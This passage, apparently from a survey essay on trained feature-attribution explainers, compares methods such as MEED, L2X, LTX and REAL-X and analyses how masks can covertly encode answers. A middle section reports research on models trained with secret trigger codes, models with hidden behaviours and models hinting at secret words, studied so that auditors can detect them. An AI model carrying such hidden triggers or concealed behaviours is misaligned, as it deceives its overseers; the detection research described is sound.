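| "shine" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| "Baltimore" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The method also includes a penalty that pulls the explainer's own scores towards the blend and weakens in the same way. Liang and colleagues set the penalty's weight to zero on every dataset except ImageNet.

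On IMDB, the warm start sped up early training but made almost no difference to the result. Given only the ten selected words, the black box repeated its original label on 98.5 percent of reviews with the warm start and 98.4 percent without it. So the weak training signal seems to have slowed training without making the final explainer worse, at least when the explainer already had the output. Anyone with a true black box can therefore leave out the warm start, which relies on Gradient × Input and so needs access to the model's internals.

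### Earlier explainers that received the answer

Other researchers had already given explainers the model's output. In *Learning to Explain with Complemental Examples* (Kanehira and Harada, 2018), a network justifies an image classifier's decision with an attribute ("because color is red") and a set of example pictures. The part that chooses the attribute receives the image and the class, converts them into equal-length lists of numbers, and adds the lists together.

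The closest precedent is *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019). Their system explains its own classifications rather than those of an outside black box. One network, the selector, picks words from a text, and another, the predictor, classifies the text from those words alone. Yu and colleagues thought such systems performed poorly partly because the selector had no access to the outcome it was supposed to justify. In their "introspective" version, a separately trained classifier first reads the whole text and predicts a label. This label sets the starting state of the selector, which then processes the text word by word.

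Yu and colleagues tested this on beer reviews, predicting whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance. The selector could keep about 10 percent of the words. People had marked which sentences were about appearance, so the researchers could also check whether the selected words came from those sentences. A classifier that read the full text was 87.6 percent accurate.

| Selector's input | Adversary | Accuracy from selected words | Selected words in the right sentences |
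|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| Text and predicted label | No | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| Text | Yes | 83.5% | 86.5% |
| Text and predicted label | Yes | 86.2% | 85.7% |

Without an adversary, giving the selector the label raised accuracy by five points, but far more of the selected words came from sentences on other topics. In a harder test, which used only the reviews' sentences about appearance, the introspective selector's words gave 87.0 percent accuracy. A new classifier trained on the words it had left out reached 85.8 percent, so it was missing many useful words. From a review that compared a beer to swamp water, it picked "looks", "no", "no" and a full stop.

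Yu and colleagues attribute this to encoding, in which a selector that has the label conveys it through which words it keeps, whatever those words mean. Their adversary, which resembles MEED's, mostly prevented this. With the adversary in place, giving the selector the label still raised accuracy by 2.7 points and lowered precision by less than one point. The benefit is real, but about half as large as it was without the adversary. A rise in fidelity after adding the output is therefore weak evidence of better explanations unless something rules out encoding.

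Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, were warier of giving the explainer the prediction. They treat explanation as communication, in which an explainer receives a text and a classifier's prediction and passes a few words to a "layperson", a simple model that tries to guess the prediction. They worried that the two would settle on a trivial code when trained together, so they banned very common words from the messages and hid the prediction from the explainer some of the time. By the end of training, the explainer received the prediction in only 20 percent of cases, whereas MEED's explainer always receives it.

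### Whether the loss already supplies the output

LTX is based on the opposite view to MEED. It comes from another paper called *Learning to Explain*, by Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023). Like Dabkowski and Gal, they train the explainer by running the explained model on masked images and passing gradients back through it. The loss is low if the mask keeps little of the image and the model's prediction for the masked image matches its prediction for the complete one.

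Barkan and colleagues first write the explainer as $e(x, y)$, which takes the model's output $y$ as an input. They point out that the loss already contains $y$, so information about it reaches the explainer through the explained model. They conclude that supplying $y$ directly is optional, and their experiments use $e(x)$.

This is persuasive for LTX, whose explainer can get the same information in two other ways. To explain a vision transformer, LTX starts the explainer as a copy of that transformer and adds a small network that scores each of the image's 196 patches. The explainer therefore starts with everything it needs to compute the prediction itself. LTX also continues training the explainer on each new image for up to 25 steps, with the prediction in the loss, so the output reaches the explainer through training instead of as an input. If the user puts a different class in the loss,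 the map of patch scores changes to suit that class.

Most neural explainers aren't trained further on each new input. The losses of L2X and MEED also contain the black box's output, as the predictor's target, but they are computed only during training. For a new review, an explainer without output feedback therefore has to infer the prediction from the text. The less accurately it can do this, the more the missing output matters. A copy of the black box can infer the prediction almost perfectly, but a small network may infer it poorly for the mixed review about superb acting and a tedious plot.

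LTX shows that an explainer can do well without taking the model's output as input. On a vision transformer, deleting pixels in the order LTX ranked them lowered the average probability of the predicted class to 11.1 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for the best of six other methods. Barkan and colleagues chose when to stop training by a closely related deletion test, which helps LTX's score. Some newer designs also omit the output. The mask network in *Hide&Seek* takes only the input, and the explainer in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) works from the input and the model's internal features.

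### What the output can add

Most classifiers are deterministic, which means that the same input always gives the same output. For such a model $f$, anything an explainer can do with the input and the output, another explainer can do with the input alone. Given any $E(x, y)$, define

$$E'(x) = E(x, f(x)).$$

The new explainer computes the output itself and then proceeds as before, so it produces the same masks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the whole selector in their own system is still "essentially a function of X", because the predicted label depends only on the text. They use this fact to extend a theorem they had proved for selectors without the label.

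The same point holds in terms of information. If $T$ is the correct mask for a given model, then

$$H(T \mid X, f(X)) = H(T \mid X),$$

because someone who has the input and unlimited computing power already has the output. (A chatbot that samples its answers is different. The same prompt could have produced another answer, so the answer it actually gave is new information.)

Real explainers don't have unlimited computing power, and *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to measure what this costs them. Their example is an encrypted message. In principle it contains as much information as the plain text, since a powerful enough computer could decrypt it, but an ordinary reader can use almost none of it. They therefore measure information relative to a family of models $\mathcal{V}$, such as all networks of a certain size.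 The uncertainty that remains is the lowest cross-entropy that any model $q$ in the family can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \min_{q \in \mathcal{V}}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 q(Y \mid X)\bigr].$$

The usable information is the amount by which $X$ lowers this figure:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Suppose again that a black box labels half of all reviews positive, and that the best network in the family guesses the label from the text with 90 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time. The text then carries 0.53 bits of usable information about the label. If the label comes with the text, the network can copy it, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The ordinary mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the theory to datasets, makes the general point that a feature computed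 from the input can make existing information more usable but cannot add any.

Output feedback can therefore help only by making the explainer's task easier, and it should help most when the explainer is weak compared with the black box. It will probably help MEED's explainer for handwritten digits, which has only three layers of 3 × 3 filters. If the filters move one pixel at a time, each pixel's score depends on a 7 × 7 patch of the 28 × 28 image. (The paper lists a step of three pixels, but this is probably a misprint, because it would leave only four scores for the whole image.) A patch that size often won't show whether the digit is a 3 or an 8, so the extra channel adds useful information by including the black box's decision with every patch. A deeper explainer could infer that decision from the image.

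Making the label easier to guess doesn't guarantee a better mask. If a review contains nothing but praise, the important words are much the same whether or not the explainer is sure of the label. The output should help most with mixed reviews and with the black box's mistakes, such as the Bollywood review it wrongly classified as positive. Training explainers of increasing size, each with and without the output, could show whether the benefit disappears as the explainer grows. Liang and colleagues' comparison on IMDB used a single explainer design, so it can't show whether a larger network would make the output unnecessary.

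### One output does not identify a model

The argument for giving the explainer the model's output began with the idea that the output could substitute for the model itself. Suppose two simple models each take two binary inputs. The model $f_1(x) = x_1$ returns the first input, and $f_2(x) = x_2$ returns the second.

| Input | Output of $f_1$ | Output of $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
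| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1), both models return 1, but $f_1$ does so because of the first input and $f_2$ because of the second. An explainer that serves both models receives the same data, (1, 1) and 1, in both cases, so it has to give the same explanation, which is wrong for one of them.

The output still helps a shared explainer. If the two models and the four inputs are all equally likely, an explainer that receives only the input names the right feature half the time. With the output, it can tell the models apart at (0, 1) and (1, 0) but still has to guess when the input is (0, 0) or (1, 1), so it is right three quarters of the time. Identifying the model takes 1 bit, and the output provides half a bit on average. With more candidate models, more of them would generally remain possible after one output.

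Giving the explainer more of the model's outputs helps. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) built one explainer for many models. It receives the row to be explained, the model's prediction for that row, and a reference table of other rows with their predictions. They trained it on many artificial datasets, each with its own small network and calculated Shapley values, and then applied it to new datasets without querying the models. The explainer needs the predictions because they are its only evidence about the model.

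Even a full table of predictions may not determine how a model should be explained. If the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), $f_1$ and $f_2$ agree on every row. Fonseca and Stoyanovich accept that models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values. They therefore aim for explanations that are "true to the data" rather than "true to the model". In practice, their explainer outputs an average over the explanations that its training makes plausible. On 11 public datasets, the correlation between its scores and the SHAP values of a random forest ranged from 0.10 to 0.90.

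MEED isn't in this position, because Liang and colleagues train a separate explainer for every black box. An explainer trained on the outputs of $f_1$ does well by keeping the first input, since the predictor can recover every output from it and can only guess from the second. Unless it resorts to encoding, it will select the first input at (1, 1), whether or not it receives the output. An explainer trained on $f_2$ will select the second. Training on a model's outputs makes the explainer's weights depend on that model, so leaving the model out of the explainer's input doesn't by itself cause the sanity problem.

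An explainer that receives the model's output can still highlight a feature the model ignores. In the bank example, the dollar and euro columns hold the same information, so the model's decision is the same number whichever column it uses. The output therefore doesn't help the explainer pick the right column.

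## Can the explainer be given the model itself?

A developer who can inspect the bank's model can answer the question that its outputs leave open. If every weight on the euro column is zero, the model ignores euros. Few networks are that easy to read, so researchers have trained explainers that take a model's internals as input. Some receive its hidden states (also called activations), the numbers a network calculates between its input and its output. Others receive the weights, or start training as a copy of the model.

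### Making masks from hidden states

*Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability* (Phillips, Goh and Hodas, 2019) splits a trained network into a part that turns the input into features and a part that turns the features into a prediction. The explainer receives the features and produces a mask for the original input. Training favours small masks that keep the frozen network's prediction accurate. One of the trained networks was a 164-layer image classifier that condenses each photograph into 256 numbers before choosing a class. The explainer produced a 32 × 32 mask from those numbers alone.

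On IMDB reviews, masking lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 84.7 to 81.8 percent. In another test, on how well chemicals dissolve in water, masking slightly reduced the typical prediction error, from 0.846 to 0.831. That is a bad sign in an explanation, because the explainer may have been correcting the network instead of describing it. The mask values in this test could exceed 1, which allowed the explainer to amplify parts of a molecule as well as hide them.

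Hidden states can also limit how much information the explainer has. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, saw this as an advantage because they were worried about hindsight bias. Suppose a network determines whether a list contains more 8s than 1s, and the list is 8, 3, 1, 8, 5, 8. A search for the smallest input that preserves the answer keeps only one 8, because one 8 still outnumbers zero 1s. But the network answers over 99 percent of such questions correctly, so it must be counting all the 8s and 1s. The search could delete most of those digits only because it already had the answer.

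Their method, DiffMask, trains a small classifier for every layer of the network. The classifier for layer $k$ receives the hidden states up to that layer and gives input $i$ a vote, $v_i^{(k)}$, which is 1 to keep it and 0 to drop it. The mask at layer $\ell$ multiplies the votes so far,

$$z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)},$$

so one vote to drop an input is final. Training minimises the number of inputs kept, on the condition that the network's output for the masked input stays within a fixed margin of its original output.

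On the digit task, the mask based on the first layer keeps every digit, because nothing there indicates which ones to count. One layer later, after the network has combined the digits with the question, the mask keeps the 8s and 1s and drops the rest. De Cao and colleagues could work out the correct importance of each hidden state in this small network, and DiffMask matched it with an average divergence of 0.00. Exact search had a divergence of 0.27, where the worst possible is 0.69.

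They also applied DiffMask to a 24-layer version of BERT, a Google language model, as it answered a question about where the Broncos football team practised before the Super Bowl. In the passage BERT was given, the team practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. Exact search kept only the answer and discarded even the question. DiffMask at first kept the question, the verb "practised" and all the candidate places, and dropped the Marriott only between layers 13 and 16.

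This argument also counts against output feedback. A network's output exists only after its last layer, so an explainer that receives it has the most hindsight possible. MEED prevents one-word explanations by fixing the number of words, but an explainer given a mixed review and the output "negative" can still omit the praise that the network weighed against the complaints.

### A side network that shares the model's work

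*Gnothi Seauton* (2024) uses hidden states to save computation. Its method, AutoGnothi, adapts FastSHAP to transformers. An earlier adaptation trained a surrogate as large as the classifier and then an even larger explainer. AutoGnothi leaves the classifier frozen and attaches a narrow side network with the same number of layers. In a typical vision transformer, each layer represents an image patch with 768 numbers, and the side network uses 96. At every layer, a small linear map compresses the classifier's hidden state and passes it to the side network. Training otherwise follows FastSHAP, with one side network as the surrogate and another as the explainer.

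The table compares AutoGnothi with the separate explainer on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Insertion reverses the deletion test by adding patches in order of importance, so a higher score is better.

| | Separate explainer | AutoGnothi |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters in the explainer | 104.7 million | 2.4 million |
| Memory for training the explainer | 1,600 MB | 367 MB |
| Time to predict and explain | 95 ms | 53 ms |
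| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.812 | 0.795 |

Across seven combinations of model and dataset, AutoGnothi did better on the deletion test in all seven and worse on the insertion test in six, usually by small margins. Each method seems to have used its own surrogate for the tests, so small differences mean little. With the hidden states as input, explanations took far fewer computing resources and were about as good.

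The explainer's performance depends on which layers it reads. When the researchers trained an explanation module on the classifier's last layer alone, insertion fell by 0.038 and deletion rose by 0.141. *Gnothi Seauton* attributes this to the module's limited number of trainable parameters, but that is hard to reconcile with the paper's own counts, which imply that the module had about 19 million, eight times as many as AutoGnothi's explainer. A more likely reason is that the last layer has already discarded details that earlier layers still hold. Retraining the entire classifier to predict and explain at once was no better, lowered prediction accuracy by four points, and changed the model that the explanations were supposed to describe.

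### Reading the weights

Unlike hidden states, which describe how a model processes one input, the weights determine what it does with every input. Marton and colleagues (2022) trained a network that takes another network's weights and returns a readable function. An explainer like this needs an input for every weight, so it works only for the architecture it was trained on, which has to be small. A vision transformer with 86 million weights would need an explainer with 86 million inputs, and a first layer of just 100 units would then have 8.6 billion weights.

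Many different sets of weights can also compute the same function. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes, and 100 units have about $9 \times 10^{157}$ possible orders. The explainer has to learn that all of these orders are equivalent.

In most later work, the explainer takes changes in weights as input. Developers often adapt a language model to a new task with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each large one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this can cut the number of adjustable values from 16.8 million to about 66,000. The added matrices, called an adapter, are a compact record of what the extra training changed.

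Adapters have an ambiguity of their own, because different pairs of thin matrices can have the same product:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}6&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}6&2\\12&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts every adapter to a standard form before passing it to the network, so that equivalent pairs look identical. The network can then predict an adapter's attributes and its performance without running the language model.

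*LoRAcles* are language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. The researchers train adapters on small sets of documents, then train a LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents from the adapters' weights. The researchers report the best results so far on AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours. One released version, *LoRAcle*, compresses the weight change into a series of directions and inserts them into the hidden states of a 30-billion-parameter model, without running the model it describes.

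*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) reports much less success with weights alone. The researchers used adapters that had absorbed skill documents, which are instructions for a type of task. The explainers had to write out each document from the adapter's weights, and a second language model checked what share of the original's key instructions appeared in the result. As a control, the researchers also gave each explainer an adapter for a different skill.

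| Explainer | Instructions recovered | With the wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to turn weights into text | 20.9% | 23.1% |
| Writer using keywords and similar instructions found from the weights | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Writer attached to the running model and its adapter | 38.7% | 1.5% |

The first explainer did no worse with the wrong adapter, so its 20.9 percent came from generic text that suits many skills. The researchers estimate that such networks passed on about one bit of information per 1,000-token document, although identifying one of the 11,000 training skills would take 13.4 bits. Running the adapter worked better because the language model can already turn those weights into text.

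Even the best explainers recovered only 1 to 2 percent of the instructions from adapters that were trained on behaviour alone and never had the document as a training target. Most adapters in practice are trained this way. These results don't necessarily contradict those of *LoRAcles*, since answering a question about a hidden behaviour takes far less information than reconstructing a document. Swadha and colleagues also accept that better weight readers may narrow the gap.

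### Finding behaviour behind a secret code

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) also had success with running the altered model, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 adapters for a language model, each of which made it bring up a particular topic only after a secret code. With one adapter, for example, the model talks about basketball if the message begins "Your SEP code is 432". They then trained one more adapter on 4,660 of these cases so that, with it and a topic adapter both attached, the model would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?"

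On the 100 adapters held back for testing, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. A black-box method, in which another language model guessed the topic from replies to 20 ordinary questions, scored 1.38. The black-box method did about as well as the researchers' own when the 20 questions included the secret code, so the benefit of having the weights was that the researchers didn't have to find the code.

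The method works only within narrow limits. An explainer trained to report the codes themselves got none right in 100 attempts on each of five models. Another, trained on favourite topics, scored only 1.25, barely above the minimum of 1, on adapters that had learned news stories.

### Answering questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about hidden states. The oracle receives a question, such as whether a text is positive, along with some placeholder symbols. At each placeholder, the method adds a hidden state $v$ from the model under study to the oracle's own hidden state $h$:

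$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The scaling makes the added vector as long as the oracle's own, so the oracle receives the direction of $v$ but not its length. Training used about a million examples, which were questions about instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the passage that produced the hidden states. Training took ten GPU-hours for a model with eight billion parameters.

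One test used 20 models that hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On two of three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did at least as well as the best black-box method, which had the model complete a phrase like "The secret is". The oracle was often wrong, and it tended to answer even when its confidence was low.

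An explainer's correct answer may not come from the model under study. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions from earlier papers, such as which currency a country uses. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 to answer from the original model's hidden states, and compared it with the ordinary model reading the text. Both were right 64 percent of the time. For another model, Ministral, accuracy was 61 percent from hidden states and 68 percent from the text alone. They also trained a network to reconstruct the text from the hidden states, and on most of the questions, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as those from the hidden states. An explainer could therefore do well by recovering the country's name and relying on its own knowledge of currencies.

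To separate the two sources of knowledge, the researchers invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained only the target model on their biographies. The explainer, which received the target's hidden states, got every question wrong. When the researchers instead trained only the explainer on the biographies, it named the right favourite food 45 percent of the time, although the target did not contain that information.

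Karvonen and colleagues got a somewhat better result on their own version of this test, where the people were invented but the foods and sports were real, and only the target had learned the biographies. Their oracles answered about 14 percent of questions correctly for three open models, compared with 5 percent without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35 percent correctly. The oracles can therefore recover some of the target's knowledge, but an auditor couldn't rely on them.

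### Whether a model is its own best explainer

An explainer can also have access to a model by starting as a copy of it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A". They recorded what happened to its answer when they removed the hint, and trained two explainers to predict this from the text. One, a copy of Qwen3-8B, was exactly right 83.4 percent of the time. The other explainer, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 58.1 percent of the time, and Qwen3-8B without the training was right 8.9 percent of the time.

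Neither explainer received any hidden states in this test, so the copy's advantage came from its weights. To predict the effect of removing a hint, an explainer needs to work out how Qwen would answer the question without it, mistakes included, and a copy of Qwen can do this by answering the question itself. LTX's explainer has the same advantage. (In practice, a developer could get a perfect answer by deleting the hint and running the model once, so the experiment is more useful as a test of self-knowledge than as an explanation method.)

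In another test, the explainers did receive internals. They had to describe what kind of text activates a given direction in Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states. A copy of that model scored 76 out of 100, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64. When the researchers first trained a layer to translate between the two models' hidden states, the larger model's score rose to 74, so most of its disadvantage had come from reading an unfamiliar format.

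The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the broader idea the privileged access hypothesis: a model explaining itself can draw on internal information that an outside observer could not reliably recover from its behaviour. The evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of itself helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from outside models that had only its inputs and outputs, even when the outside models were stronger. But the survey cites a finding that models are no better at guessing their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their answers are) than another model's.

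*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found no advantage. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how each would respond if a prompt were different, and each model did as well on claims about the other as on claims about itself. The hint experiment used nearly the same pair of models, so the difference in results probably comes from the task. General patterns of behaviour are easy to learn from examples, but a model's particular mistakes on exam questions are hard to learn this way, and only a copy of the model makes them from the start.

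### What access buys and what it costs

Internals can distinguish models that give the same output, but hidden states alone aren't always enough. Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ each have a single hidden unit that copies the input the model uses. For the input (1, 1), the hidden unit and the output are both 1 in each model. Only the weights differ, at (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other. Two large networks are unlikely to match on thousands of hidden values, but the explainer still has to learn which differences matter.

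An explainer that reads internals is also tied to a particular model. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's hidden states, Ministral's accuracy on six types of question ranged from 0 to 20 percent. Llama's accuracy was 41 to 84 percent when it read its own hidden states.

The larger drawback is that none of these methods works on a true black box. A company explaining its own classifier can use AutoGnothi and roughly halve the computation, but a regulator who can only query a bank's model needs another approach. Queries can reveal a lot. Swadha and colleagues, for the adapters trained only on behaviour, had an AI agent run a language model with and without the adapter, look for differences and write instructions that would reproduce them.

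In a text-based game about household chores, those instructions raised the unadapted model's success rate from 25 to 58 percent. Instructions from an agent with the wrong adapter raised it to 52 percent, so most of the advice was probably common sense about chores. The result was clearer for an adapter that converted software commands into configuration files using arbitrary conventions. The unadapted model produced exactly the right file 21 percent of the time with the agent's instructions, and never with instructions based on the wrong adapter. The agent did not use either of its two tools for inspecting the model's internal signals.

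## How can a mask reveal the answer, and what prevents it?

Someone who can't inspect a model usually judges an explanation by its fidelity. But the predictor used to measure fidelity also receives the mask, and the choice of which features to hide can itself carry information. Sometimes that information is enough for the predictor to recover the output even though the visible features have little to do with it, a problem called encoding.

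### A switch that never appears

Suppose a black box has three inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. It returns $x_1$ if $x_3$ is +1 and $x_2$ if $x_3$ is −1. The explainer may select only one input, and the mask sets the other two to 0. One possible explainer selects $x_1$ when $x_3$ is +1 and $x_2$ when $x_3$ is −1.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Output | Masked input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | (+1, 0, 0) |
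| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | (0, −1, 0) |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, 0, 0) |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | (0, +1, 0) |

The predictor can always be right by returning whichever number isn't 0. But the masks never show $x_3$, so an auditor would conclude that the model ignores it. The explainer can leave $x_3$ out because the position of the number it shows reveals the value of $x_3$. A number in first place means that $x_3$ is +1.

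The selected value is much less informative by itself. If you know only that $x_1$ is +1, the output is +1 with 75 percent probability, because the output equals $x_1$ half the time and is equally likely to be +1 or -1 otherwise. The value provides 0.19 bits of information about the output, and the position provides the other 0.81.

An explainer can also ignore the values. It could select $x_1$ whenever the output is +1 and $x_2$ whenever it is −1, and the predictor could then recover the output from the position alone. Longer inputs have more than enough capacity for such codes. Choosing ten of 400 word positions can convey about 64 bits, and a positive-or-negative label requires only one.

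Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that L2X's masks do reveal the answer in practice. They trained L2X on images of handwritten digits and let it select one of the 784 pixels in each image. Its predictor still named the right digit 96.0 percent of the time, although one pixel can't distinguish ten digits. They then trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on images with random pixels hidden, so that it could not learn which digit L2X's choice of pixel signaled. Given the same single pixels, EVAL-X was right 11.4 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

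They also proved that the training rewards this. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a method like INVASE, which penalizes every selected feature, reaches its best score with masks of at most one feature. A related proof covers switches, which they call control flow features. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death, but if troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explainer can show the relevant image for each patient without ever showing the blood test.

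### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned this idea into a formal definition. Let $x_v$ be the values of a set of features $v$, and let $E_v$ be 1 if the explainer selects exactly that set and 0 otherwise. The explainer is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur,

$$p(y \mid x_v, E_v = 1) \neq p(y \mid x_v).$$

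In the example, $p(y = +1 \mid x_1 = +1)$ is 75 percent, but it rises to 100 percent for someone who also knows that the explainer chose to show $x_1$.

Puli and colleagues show that encoding requires the selected values to leave some doubt about whether the explainer would select those features, and that resolving this doubt must give information about the label. A mask that shows $x_3$ along with the input it points to is therefore not encoding, since anyone who sees that $x_3$ is +1 can tell why $x_1$ was selected. A mask that always shows $x_1$ is a poor explanation, but it isn't encoding either, because the selection adds no information about the label beyond the value of $x_1$.

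The definition also applies to explanations that don't come from a trained explainer. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a language model, to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and select every word it relied on. One review said, "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "that is it" or an instruction to swap the adjectives. Llama selected only "hollow" in the first case and only "resplendent" in the second. On more than 70 percent of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

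### An adversary that looks at the leftovers

MEED tries to prevent encoding by training the explainer against an adversarial predictor that receives only the unselected features. Liang and colleagues argue that this makes the mask independent of the output, so the ordinary predictor has to rely on the values of the selected features.

The chain rule for mutual information shows how far this works. Let $v$ now be the mask, $x_S$ the selected values, $x_{\text{rest}}$ the unselected values and $\lambda$ the adversary's weight. Both networks can infer the mask from the zeros in their input, so the explainer's score is

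$$I(x_S, v; y) - \lambda\, I(x_{\text{rest}}, v; y).$$

The chain rule splits each term into the information in the mask and the information that the values add once the mask is known:

$$I(x_S, v; y) = I(v;y) + I(x_S; y \mid v),$$
$$I(x_{\text{rest}}, v; y) = I(v;y) + I(x_{\text{rest}}; y \mid v).$$

Substituting these gives

$$(1-\lambda)\,I(v;y) + I(x_S; y \mid v) - \lambda\, I(x_{\text{rest}}; y \mid v).$$

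When $\lambda$ is 1, the first term disappears, so the explainer gains nothing from encoding information about $y$ in the mask. It also loses something, because the selected values can't add information that the mask already conveys. If the mask fully encodes $y$, the values add nothing and the score is zero. More generally, the score can't exceed $H(y) - \lambda I(v;y)$, so each bit about $y$ that the mask encodes lowers the best possible score by $\lambda$ bits.

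Here are the scores for four explainers in the three-input example:

| What the mask shows | Score at $\lambda = 1$ | Score at $\lambda = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ if the output is +1, otherwise $x_2$ | 0 | 0.999 |
| $x_1$ if $x_3$ is +1, otherwise $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Always $x_1$ | −0.31 | 0.19 |
| $x_3$ and the input it points to | 1 | 1 |

Liang and colleagues gave the adversary a weight of 0.001 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a weight of 1 for their other datasets. At a weight of 0.001, a mask that fully encodes the output scores almost as well as a perfect explanation, so the adversary offered almost no protection on MNIST.

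The mask that omits $x_3$ gets a perfect score at either weight. It depends only on $x_3$ to choose which input to show. Since $x_3$ alone carries no information about the output, the mask is independent of the output, as Liang and colleagues intended. The adversary can't detect the problem, because when the mask shows $x_1$, the remaining inputs $x_2$ and $x_3$ are useless for predicting an output that equals $x_1$. Allowing the explainer to select two inputs wouldn't fix this, because adding $x_3$ wouldn't raise the score.

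Puli and colleagues found the same flaw in two existing tests of explanations, ROAR and FRESH. They say both tests score a mask by how little the unselected features reveal about the label. On a noisy version of the switch problem, both tests give the best possible score to the mask that omits the switch.

MEED's training differs slightly from the formula. On the datasets where the adversary uses cross-entropy, including MNIST and IMDB, the explainer is trained to push the adversary towards the wrong label instead of just raising its loss. This gives a stronger signal when the adversary assigns the right label a probability close to 1, and the penalty can exceed one bit before weighting. But the penalty is still too small at the MNIST weight of 0.001. Even if the adversary gave the right label a probability of 99.9 percent, the weighted penalty would be about 0.01 bits, while encoding the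 label can gain the explainer one bit.

### What happened without the adversary

To test the adversary's effect, Liang and colleagues trained MEED on IMDB reviews with the adversary, at a weight of 1, and without it. They then gave either the ten selected words or the remaining words to the black box and to a new predictor trained on inputs with the same kind of mask. The table shows how often each network reproduced the black box's original label.

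| Words shown | Network | With adversary | Without adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | New predictor | 98.70% | 99.33% |
| Selected | Black box | 98.48% | 78.31% |
| Unselected | New predictor | 81.83% | 94.42% |
| Unselected | Black box | 59.05% | 97.62% |

Without the adversary, the new predictor recovered 99.33 percent of the labels from the selected words, but the black box recovered only 78.31 percent. The new predictor could learn a code from the masks, which the black box had never trained on. The black box also kept its label on 97.62 percent of reviews when given everything except the selected words, so it hardly needed the words that were supposed to explain its decisions.

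A low score from the black box could also mean that it handles masked reviews badly. That is unlikely to be the main reason here, because it did very well on ten-word selections from the version with the adversary.

Giving the explainer the black box's output probably made the encoding worse, because an explainer that already has the label can encode it without first predicting it from the text. L2X also has no adversary, but its explainer doesn't receive the output. On the same reviews, the new predictor and the black box both recovered about 89 percent of labels from L2X's selections.

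On MNIST, where the adversary had almost no weight, the black box still recognised 99.04 percent of the digits from the 25 selected pixels. The training allowed the explainer to encode the answer in the mask, but there is little sign that it relied on doing so. The task was also easy, since the only digits were 3 and 8.

### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, keeps the predictor from learning the explainer's code by training it only on random masks, which keep each feature with a probability of one half. The explainer learns to select a few features from which this predictor does well. Developers can train the predictor first or train both networks side by side. The results were similar because the predictor never learns from the explainer's masks in either case.

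In the three-input example, a random mask is just as likely to show $x_1$ alone when $x_3$ is −1 as when it is +1. The predictor therefore learns to give an output of +1 a probability of 75 percent when it receives only $x_1 = +1$. The mask that omits the switch now has a prediction loss of 0.42 bits, while a mask that also shows $x_3$ has a loss of zero. As long as the charge per feature is below 0.42 bits, the explainer does better by including $x_3$. (When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, showing both of them works just as well.)

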